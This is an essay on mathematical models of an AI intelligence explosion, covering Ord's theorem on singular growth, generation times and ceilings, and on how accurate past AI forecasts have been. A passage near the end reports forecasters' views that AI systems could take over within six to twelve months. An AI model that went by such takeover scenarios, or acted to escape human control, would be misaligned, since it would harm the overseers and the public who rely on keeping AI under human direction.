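*Financial bubbles* (2014), a paper on market crashes, gives a simple example. A population grows by 2 percent a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second half as long, and so on:

34.65 + 17.33 + 8.66 + … = 69.3 years

The population doubles infinitely many times in 69.3 years, so it passes every finite number before then, and the formula has no value for year 70.

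In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to nearly 2,000 years of human population estimates. The curve reached infinity on about 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says that the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Time, von Foerster did not really believe the population would reach infinity.

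The curve worked well for about three decades. It gives roughly 5.5 billion people for 1993, close to the true figure, but about 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The formula failed more than thirty years before its singularity because, as Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Researchers disagree about whether the date of a singularity means anything. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, argued that singularities do not occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Using data up to 1998, they estimated that the population singularity would fall in 2052, give or take ten years, while a simpler fit to the same data gave 2078. They noted that population growth had peaked around 1970 and thought the transition might have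 begun.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, reply that such equations leave out the limits that slow real growth, so the predicted singularity date is practically unrelated to when those limits take effect. They also think the date is almost impossible to estimate reliably. The population data favour their view, because forty more years of data moved the date by decades, and an 80-year error in when the transition begins is small only relative to a two-thousand-year timescale.

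A model can still be useful even if it eventually fails. Ord points out that a curve with a singularity might describe AI well for only a short time but still cover a very large range of ability, because growth would be so fast.

### Why early data barely separate the possible futures

To use such a model, a forecaster has to estimate r. The equation is easiest to study with its constant set to 1:

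dA/dt = A^r

Here A is the efficiency or ability of AI systems, starting at 1, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The time needed to reach a given level is

t = (A^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r)

or ln(A) when r is exactly 1. If time is in years, three nearby values of r give these results:

| | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after one year | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Years to reach 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 | 5 |
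| Years to reach a trillion | 148 | 28 | 9.4 |
| Years to reach infinity | never | never | 10 |

After one year, the highest value is only about 11 percent above the lowest. Measurements of AI, such as METR's time horizons, are much less precise than that. Yet the three cases reach a trillion at dates more than a century apart.

With r at 1.1, a 1 percent error in the starting value of A moves the singularity by less than four days, but raising r by about 1 percent, to 1.11, brings it forward by 11 months. In chaos, by contrast, the main problem is a small error in the starting point.

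Analysts have run into the same difficulty with real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four curves to METR's results, and all four described the past about equally well. If growth is steadily exponential, the time horizon reaches 125 years of human work in mid-2032, on average. If growth steadily accelerates, it reaches that level at the end of 2029. If growth levels off, it almost never reaches even one month. The analyst also tried a curve with a singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity came from the initial assumptions, and the data did not change it.

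In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time-horizon data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make their own forecast. The time horizon has since risen to a working week, so growth had not peaked by February, but the data available then could not show whether it had.

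METR (2026) accepts that time horizons may eventually grow faster than exponentially, since AGI would arguably have an infinite time horizon. It warned in January that the AI Futures Project's timelines model was highly sensitive to how much faster they grow, and that there was little data on this.

### Progress in rounds

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, while AI systems improve in rounds. A developer trains a system, uses it for research, and then trains a successor. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. A round of AI development, whose length Ord calls the generation time, may last months or years.

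If all rounds take equally long, A can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much each round adds. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². In the continuous version, where dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year. With one-year rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This eventually outpaces every exponential, but A is still finite after any number of rounds. Bellina and colleagues likewise point out that if population grows in steps, one can keep calculating past the supposed singularity.

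Ord therefore distinguishes singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, from growth that is merely faster than exponential. In the research equation the two always go together, because any r above 1 produces both. They can come apart in other continuous equations, such as

dA/dt = A × ln(A)

Ord suggests that this might describe a population of AI researchers, A, who each become slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. Starting from 2, A would be about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four, with no singularity. Growth this fast without a singularity is a rather special case among continuous equations, but Ord considers it normal when progress comes in rounds.

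### What singular growth requires

For singular growth, generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. If Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is what that round adds to A, Ord's theorem is:

A has a singularity if and only if Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

A passes every level within a finite time if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time and their gains add up to more than any limit. If only finitely many rounds fit, each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A never gets past a fixed level.

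Ord, drawing on Solomonoff's work, gives an example that meets both conditions. AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and each round doubles computing speed. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next round takes half as long. If the first round takes two years, the rounds take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

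Another of his examples fails because A stays finite on every date, even though each round multiplies it by 2^A. The rounds last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. They shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit. A hundred rounds take 5.2 years, and a million take 14.4.

A tiny change to the timing reverses the result. If round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, and A has a singularity even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

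For practical forecasting, though, the distinction can be misleading. Starting from 1, the process with no singularity reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or 25 months. The process with a singularity runs for 101 years, and two days before the end it has gained less than 1,000 in total. The first is a much greater concern for anyone planning for the next decade. Ord acknowledges that his categories depend on what happens as A or time goes to infinity. He hopes they will also be natural for real, finite processes, but says this is not guaranteed.

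Reports on AI progress usually give doubling times, which depend on both how long each round takes and how much it gains. If the gains grow quickly enough, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while every round takes as long as before. So a falling doubling time, like that of METR's time horizon, is not evidence of approaching singular growth. A rising growth rate isn't either. If ability grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would still be finite at every later date.

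### How an explosion could slow down

Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to bring generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign the software around its model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI systems better, and the gains from redesigning it would soon run out. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

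If generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI systems take over more of the research and rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress slows and levels off.

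Suppose each round makes AI systems 50 percent better. They improve 1.5-fold a year with one round a year, and 130-fold with one round a month. A forecaster who fitted a singular curve to the second phase might predict well for a while, then overestimate progress in the third by a wide margin.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) examined one likely obstacle, the time it takes to train each new system. It concluded that retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because better algorithms would also make training faster. It estimated that the explosion would take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion would last more than ten months with a 100-day run and more than seven with a 30-day run.

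The ceiling in the last phase could have several causes:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and could lose a game in which its opponent had too large an advantage.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has one star, and expanding to others would be slow.
- Silicon chips may have a limit far below what physics allows.
- Neural networks may have a limit far below what the best possible algorithm could do on the same chips.
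- Training data may lack information about some skills, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words.
- The first self-improving systems may have weaknesses that stop the process early.

An explosion could therefore end well short of perfect reasoning, and different explosions might end at different levels. Forecasters who assume that an explosion ends in an all-knowing or perfectly rational AI are treating the first limit as the only one that matters.

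The data limit might be weaker than it looks. A researcher at Forethought looked for strong data bottlenecks and doubted that they would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. The researcher was considering the objection that developers would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that their software ceiling equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, with effective training compute growing about tenfold a year. An explosion that reached such a ceiling within a year or two would be very disruptive but still finite.

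A ceiling may also be almost undetectable in early data. In the standard S-shaped curve, growth slows in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling that AI has reached. If the ceiling is at 10,000, growth is only 1 percent slower at a level of 100 than it would be with no ceiling, and 10 percent slower at 1,000.

### What measurements over a finite period can show

Suppose researchers could measure A perfectly. They would still be unable to tell whether growth was singular unless they knew the form of the equation. Consider three AI projects:

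| | Until A reaches 1,000 | After that | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | dA/dt = A^1.1 | the same | Infinity after 10 years |
| Second | dA/dt = A^1.1 | dA/dt = 2A | Exponential growth, no singularity |
| Third | dA/dt = A^0.9 | dA/dt = A^1.1 / 4 | Infinity after about 30 years |

The first two are identical for five years, so no measurement in that period could distinguish them. For its first ten years, the third looks like a loop that is fizzling out. A grows at almost the same speed just before and just after each equation changes, so no jump is visible.

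Ord's general result is that a singularity depends on the relationship between A and its growth all the way to infinity. Slow growth over one range can be offset by faster growth over another. Researchers can measure only a finite range, so without strong assumptions about the equation they can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth.

This also limits what we can learn from the elasticity of growth, which is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1 percent. Ord would treat an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. The 15 percent threshold of Cunningham and colleagues is also a local measurement. If AI research passed it, this would show that the acceleration was sustaining itself at the time, but not how long it would last.

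The result is less discouraging for short-range forecasts. Someone who measured the first two projects well in their third year could accurately predict their fourth without knowing which project was which.

Ord recommends that forecasters also look at how the elasticity has been changing, and how quickly and how far generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report generation times for both their main training and the later training that rewards checkable answers.

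### What abundant compute would do to generation time

More chips would shorten some parts of a round. Suppose a round takes 200 days: 100 for training, 60 for experiments and 40 for tests and decisions that depend on people or the outside world. If abundant compute cut training and experiments to a combined ten days, a round would take 50 days, and a developer could complete about seven a year instead of fewer than two. More chips could never bring a round below 40 days, which allows about nine a year. That limit would make singular growth impossible, but if each round doubled ability, nine rounds would still multiply it by 512.

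AI systems might lower this minimum by taking over some of the tests and decisions, but they could not remove it entirely. Some training steps must happen in sequence, and a test of how a system affects its users has to wait for those effects. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on recursive self-improvement, adds that validating improvements may come to require more resources, and that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily make the next one shorter.

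Developers might use some of the extra compute to train larger models instead of saving time. Epoch AI notes that they do not want to wait six months before they can begin to fine-tune a model and prepare it for use, yet the largest training runs have been getting longer. Singular growth requires this part of generation time to shrink.

Ord's theorem assumes that each round adds a finite amount, so it would not apply to literally infinite compute. Effective compute would then become infinite immediately, without any self-improvement. But Ord doubts that a system with unlimited effective compute would necessarily excel at tasks where no program can reliably check the answer. If it did not, effective compute would have a singularity while a broader measure of ability stayed finite.

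Physicists have had a similar problem. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one singularity at its edge and another at its centre. It took physicists decades to establish that the one at the edge came only from the coordinates he had used, while the one at the centre remained in any coordinates.

### What Ord's model leaves out

The theorem treats the lengths of the rounds separately from the gains they produce. But a better AI researcher would probably shorten the next round, and a forecaster would need to know by how much. Ord assumes an answer in the example about computing speed, but does not estimate one for real AI systems or give any dates.

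Ord also describes several feedback loops, lasting from seconds to decades, but does not model how they would interact when they run at the same time. It is also unclear what A should measure. Recent models mostly use efficiency, but a company could also make each AI researcher more intelligent, and he says the lack of modelling of this remains an important gap.

Ord sets aside the risks of an intelligence explosion and how people might respond to them. He mentions that laws or company policies could limit how much AI systems improve each month, or enforce pauses at certain levels of ability. A compulsory pause after every round of improvement would set a minimum generation time, so whether growth could be singular would then depend on politics.

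## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Takeoff models rely on numbers that nobody has measured well, and many people have predicted when powerful AI would arrive without using a model. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Vinge expected one between 2005 and 2030. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival yet, but we can score many smaller forecasts about test scores, company revenues and mathematical problems. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, though in the past two years most have underestimated it.

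### What AI researchers expected

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, with 2,778 participants. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare it with similar surveys from 2016 and 2022. Participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every job better and more cheaply. The dates for an even chance were:

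| Survey | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for every job moved by 48 years. A well-calibrated forecaster can't predict which way her forecast will move next, because if she could, she would move it now. One large change therefore doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was careless, but it suggests that most researchers were unsure of their dates. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 participants had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

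Researchers have also moved their dates later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the participants from 2016. This group's date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076 in those three years. Of 18 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, that appeared in all of the surveys by Grace and colleagues, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. The forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job are 69 years apart. This is surprising because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. One possible reason is that participants considered several specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before they answered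 the question about all jobs.

The forecasts also depended on whether participants were asked for years or for probabilities. Half of them said how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines could do every task, and their answers put the 50 percent chance 17 years away, in 2040. The other half gave the probability that machines could do this within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers put the 50 percent chance 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

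The results also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they have to fit a curve to each participant's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The published result of the 2016 survey is 2058 in *Forecasting AI Progress* but 2061 in the later paper.

### Scoring the forecasters

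Forecasts about the next few years are easier to check. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and biology and others superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions about world events. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall. On AI, both did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

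| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast on the olympiad question gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the outcomes were related, because language models had improved faster than expected at almost everything, so together they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

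Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, forecast what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 41% |
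| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in software repair and greatly overestimated public concern, but they predicted only about half the actual revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion, because revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

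Epoch AI also found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later. Knowing who forecast 2025 accurately therefore helps little in deciding whose date for AGI to trust. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks the tests measure progress towards it and the other does not.

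Over the following months, progress moved further ahead of most forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of several groups, including his own. In August 2025, as a member of an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent in September 2026. Most forecasters expected the METR time horizon at 80 percent success to be three hours by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached that in April.

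Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and he assumed it might fall back to the older trend. He also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, even though it looks tiny.

According to Todd, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. They also made bolder predictions that have not yet been resolved. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6 percent. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or national output.

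Todd's scores cover a period of unusually fast progress, which makes the optimists look good. The same exercise a year earlier might have been less favorable to them. Wiblin (2026) recalls that many people moved their dates for AGI earlier when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then, in the second half of 2025, moved them even later than they had been before the release.

In the spring of 2026, before most of the year's surprises, the same expert panel gave new dates for AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AGI here meant AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

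The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first appeared to report that its panel saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panelists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. The two figures can be very different. If every panelist were certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of the panel to misjudge it, the answer would still be 23 percent. The institute corrected its wording after a reader pointed this out.

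### A five-year forecast that mostly held up

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model, and later to turn such models into agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. He expected the age of the AI assistant to begin in 2026. These predictions are close to what developers did.

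He expected some things to happen later than they did. In his story, AI first plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but a system from Meta played at about that level in 2022. He also imagined AI-driven propaganda and censorship dividing the internet among political camps, which has happened much less than he expected.

The story is good evidence that somebody could foresee the general course of AI development five years ahead, though people remember it partly because so much of it came true. Kokotajlo had meant to continue it to AGI and beyond, but he later wrote that he had "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

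### How AI 2027 has done so far

Kokotajlo later wrote the continuation with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems that automate coding and then reach superintelligence, all within 2027. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Both can be true because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still give 70 percent to all the years after it.

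In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the events they had placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75 percent.

The average combines large errors in both directions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. But its annualized revenue at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, far above the scenario's $38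 billion for the largest AI company.

Progress on METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on the graph the group had published. The two figures differ because the graph contained a mistake.

The scenario's description of AI agents in 2025 was accurate. In it, agents were sold as personal assistants that few people used, while specialised agents began to change programming. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which seems not to have happened.

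Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depended on how they averaged. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75 to 84 percent. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined, but he relies on the group's own later estimate that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. A forecast with an error of that size can still be more useful than one that places events ten years too late.

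FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the scenario's timelines, had predicted from the start that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought.

### A confident forecast on the other side

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) defended the opposite view in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. By transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. They listed ten things that would all have to go right, gave each a probability on the assumption that the others had, and multiplied:

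0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The first factor is the chance that people invent suitable algorithms by then. The third, which is the lowest, is the chance that an AI system equal to a person costs less than $25 an hour to run. The last five are the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, wars, pandemics and economic depressions.

No single factor looks absurd, and the method forces a forecaster to consider obstacles that a trend line leaves out. But small errors compound when they all go the same way. Ten equal factors of about 58 percent would give the same product. If each were 80 percent instead, the result would be 11 percent, or 27 times as high. It is also hard to estimate the tenth factor while assuming that the first nine steps have succeeded. If people had already invented the algorithms, the robots and the chip factories, they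 would probably have found ways to cut running costs too.

The forecast runs until 2043, and it could still prove right because of the need for cheap robots. But there have already been several surprises in AI, and a probability of 0.4 percent leaves almost no room for more.

### One group's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so changes in its forecasts are easy to follow. In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind AI 2027 with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Other observers had also found 2025 undramatic. In August, ryan_greenblatt noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps.

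Newspapers reported that the forecasters were backing down from their predictions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that these articles contained substantial errors. The model's forecast had changed more than the personal forecasts of some of the people behind it. The old model had predicted a superhuman coder in late 2028, but Eli Lifland had never fully trusted it, and his own median was 2030.

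Within four months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the shift, moving Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had updated its measurements, and new models had kept to the faster trend, so both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one.

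In August 2026 the group added two new methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. The dates hardly changed, and Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. Their agreement was weaker support than it seemed, because he had supplied the key guesses for each.

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent.

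All the forecasters now expect that in 2027 an AI company could do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They checked the 2027 date against their own model, which gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, and against simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

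Most of this depends on a single estimate from METR, which has a range of 1.3 to 3. If the true figure was 1.3 and AI's share was the same, AI alone had sped up progress only about 1.2-fold. The group also had not worked out why its model failed to predict the past three months, so its forecast for the next twelve may also be wrong.

A forecaster who gives many events a 4 percent chance should see some of them happen. The large shifts in forecast dates after a few months' news are a more worrying sign for forecastability. Even Lifland, who follows the subject full time, moved his median for automated coding by more than a year and a half in a single update.

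### Others who moved, and some who did not

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people who changed their AI forecasts in November 2026. Christiano, once the main defender of a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. Several of these forecasters were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their dates independently.

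Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. One of the best informed is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has long argued that AGI is decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

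Erdil is therefore not certain that the AI Futures Project is wrong. The two sides' probabilities for the next two years differ by a factor of about two or three, so they disagree much less about that period than about the median date. If Erdil's median is right, full automation is more likely than not by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave it less than a 1 percent chance by that year.

### The mathematics of 2026

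Mathematics is a harder test of foresight than benchmark scores, because nobody knew the answers in advance. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI systems, which was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In September, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, followed in November.

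Forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before. Here, there had been fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, or less than one a year. A forecaster using that rate would have expected less than half a solution in six months, which was too low by a factor of more than 60.

Experts did poorly too. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd himself had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer. According to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, it gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, which is roughly 4 percent a year.

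A few people foresaw the trend. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have been lucky, but there was evidence for his view at the time. The more optimistic panelists pointed to AI's gold medals at the mathematics olympiad and its rising scores on FrontierMath. The pessimists answered that school competitions use known techniques and last an afternoon, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. The objection was reasonable, and Todd had shared a version of it, but the skills carried over to research much better than the pessimists expected.

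Predicting a particular result would have been much harder, as matrix multiplication illustrates. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Over decades, researchers had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November, that the minimum exponent is exactly 9/4. With that exponent, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8.

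A forecaster in 2025 could have predicted that AI would find a faster method, and perhaps that it would settle the question. Nobody is known to have guessed 9/4, though anyone could have, and there was no good reason to prefer it to 2.2 or 2.3. The reasons for 9/4 are in the proof, and anyone who had them would already have made the discovery, as Popper argued. Informed opinion helped little because it favoured the wrong number.

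The answers to some other problems were easier to guess. Most mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they were right about the answer without knowing when a proof would come or how it would work. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind maps some smaller space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's Claude answered no in December by constructing a counterexample. A random guess between yes and no would have had an even chance of being right, but it would not have produced the counterexample.

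Someone could have used the record of human results to forecast fairly closely what share of the AI results would be counterexamples, but not how many problems AI would solve. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, although many people had thought that AI would be good mainly at finding counterexamples.

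## Which forecasting methods remain useful?

Extending a trend still works fairly well for forecasting inputs and test scores about a year ahead, though it did little to predict the mathematical results of 2026. Forecasters have other methods for harder targets, but most produce forecasts less specific than a date.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Targets it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | A precise "if" and people's judgement | A probability that applies only if the condition is met | Dates, speed after a milestone, effects on the world |
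| Bounds | A law of physics or a budget | A limit, with no probability attached | Input trends, effects on the world |
| Leading indicators | A regular measurement and a threshold | A signal to act or think again | Dates, speed after a milestone |
| Scenarios and wargames | Assumptions, and people to work out what follows | Possible events and gaps in existing plans | Particular actions, effects on the world |
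| Robust decision making | A list of policies, a list of futures and a score for each pair | A policy that does tolerably in all the futures | Effects on the world |

None of them can reliably name an invention in advance. A scenario may happen to include the right one, but so may a novel.

### Conditional forecasts

Answering a conditional question, such as how fast AI would improve if compute grew 25-fold a year, doesn't require guessing whether compute will grow that fast.

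In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. Tripling meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to meet that threshold.

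| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

With the condition, the gap between the groups shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. They had disagreed more about whether anyone would build such AI systems in time than about how the systems would affect the pace of progress. Finding the source of a disagreement may be the best use of conditional forecasts, because both sides then know what to watch.

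An event that people already expect can't change their forecasts much when it happens. Both groups thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would be uninformative, since many participants expected it by 2027 anyway. An overall probability is the average of the probabilities with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is. If a superforecaster gave AI a one in four chance of succeeding at the month-long projects, her overall 8 percent would be ¼ × 18 percent (with success) plus ¾ × 4.7 percent (without it).

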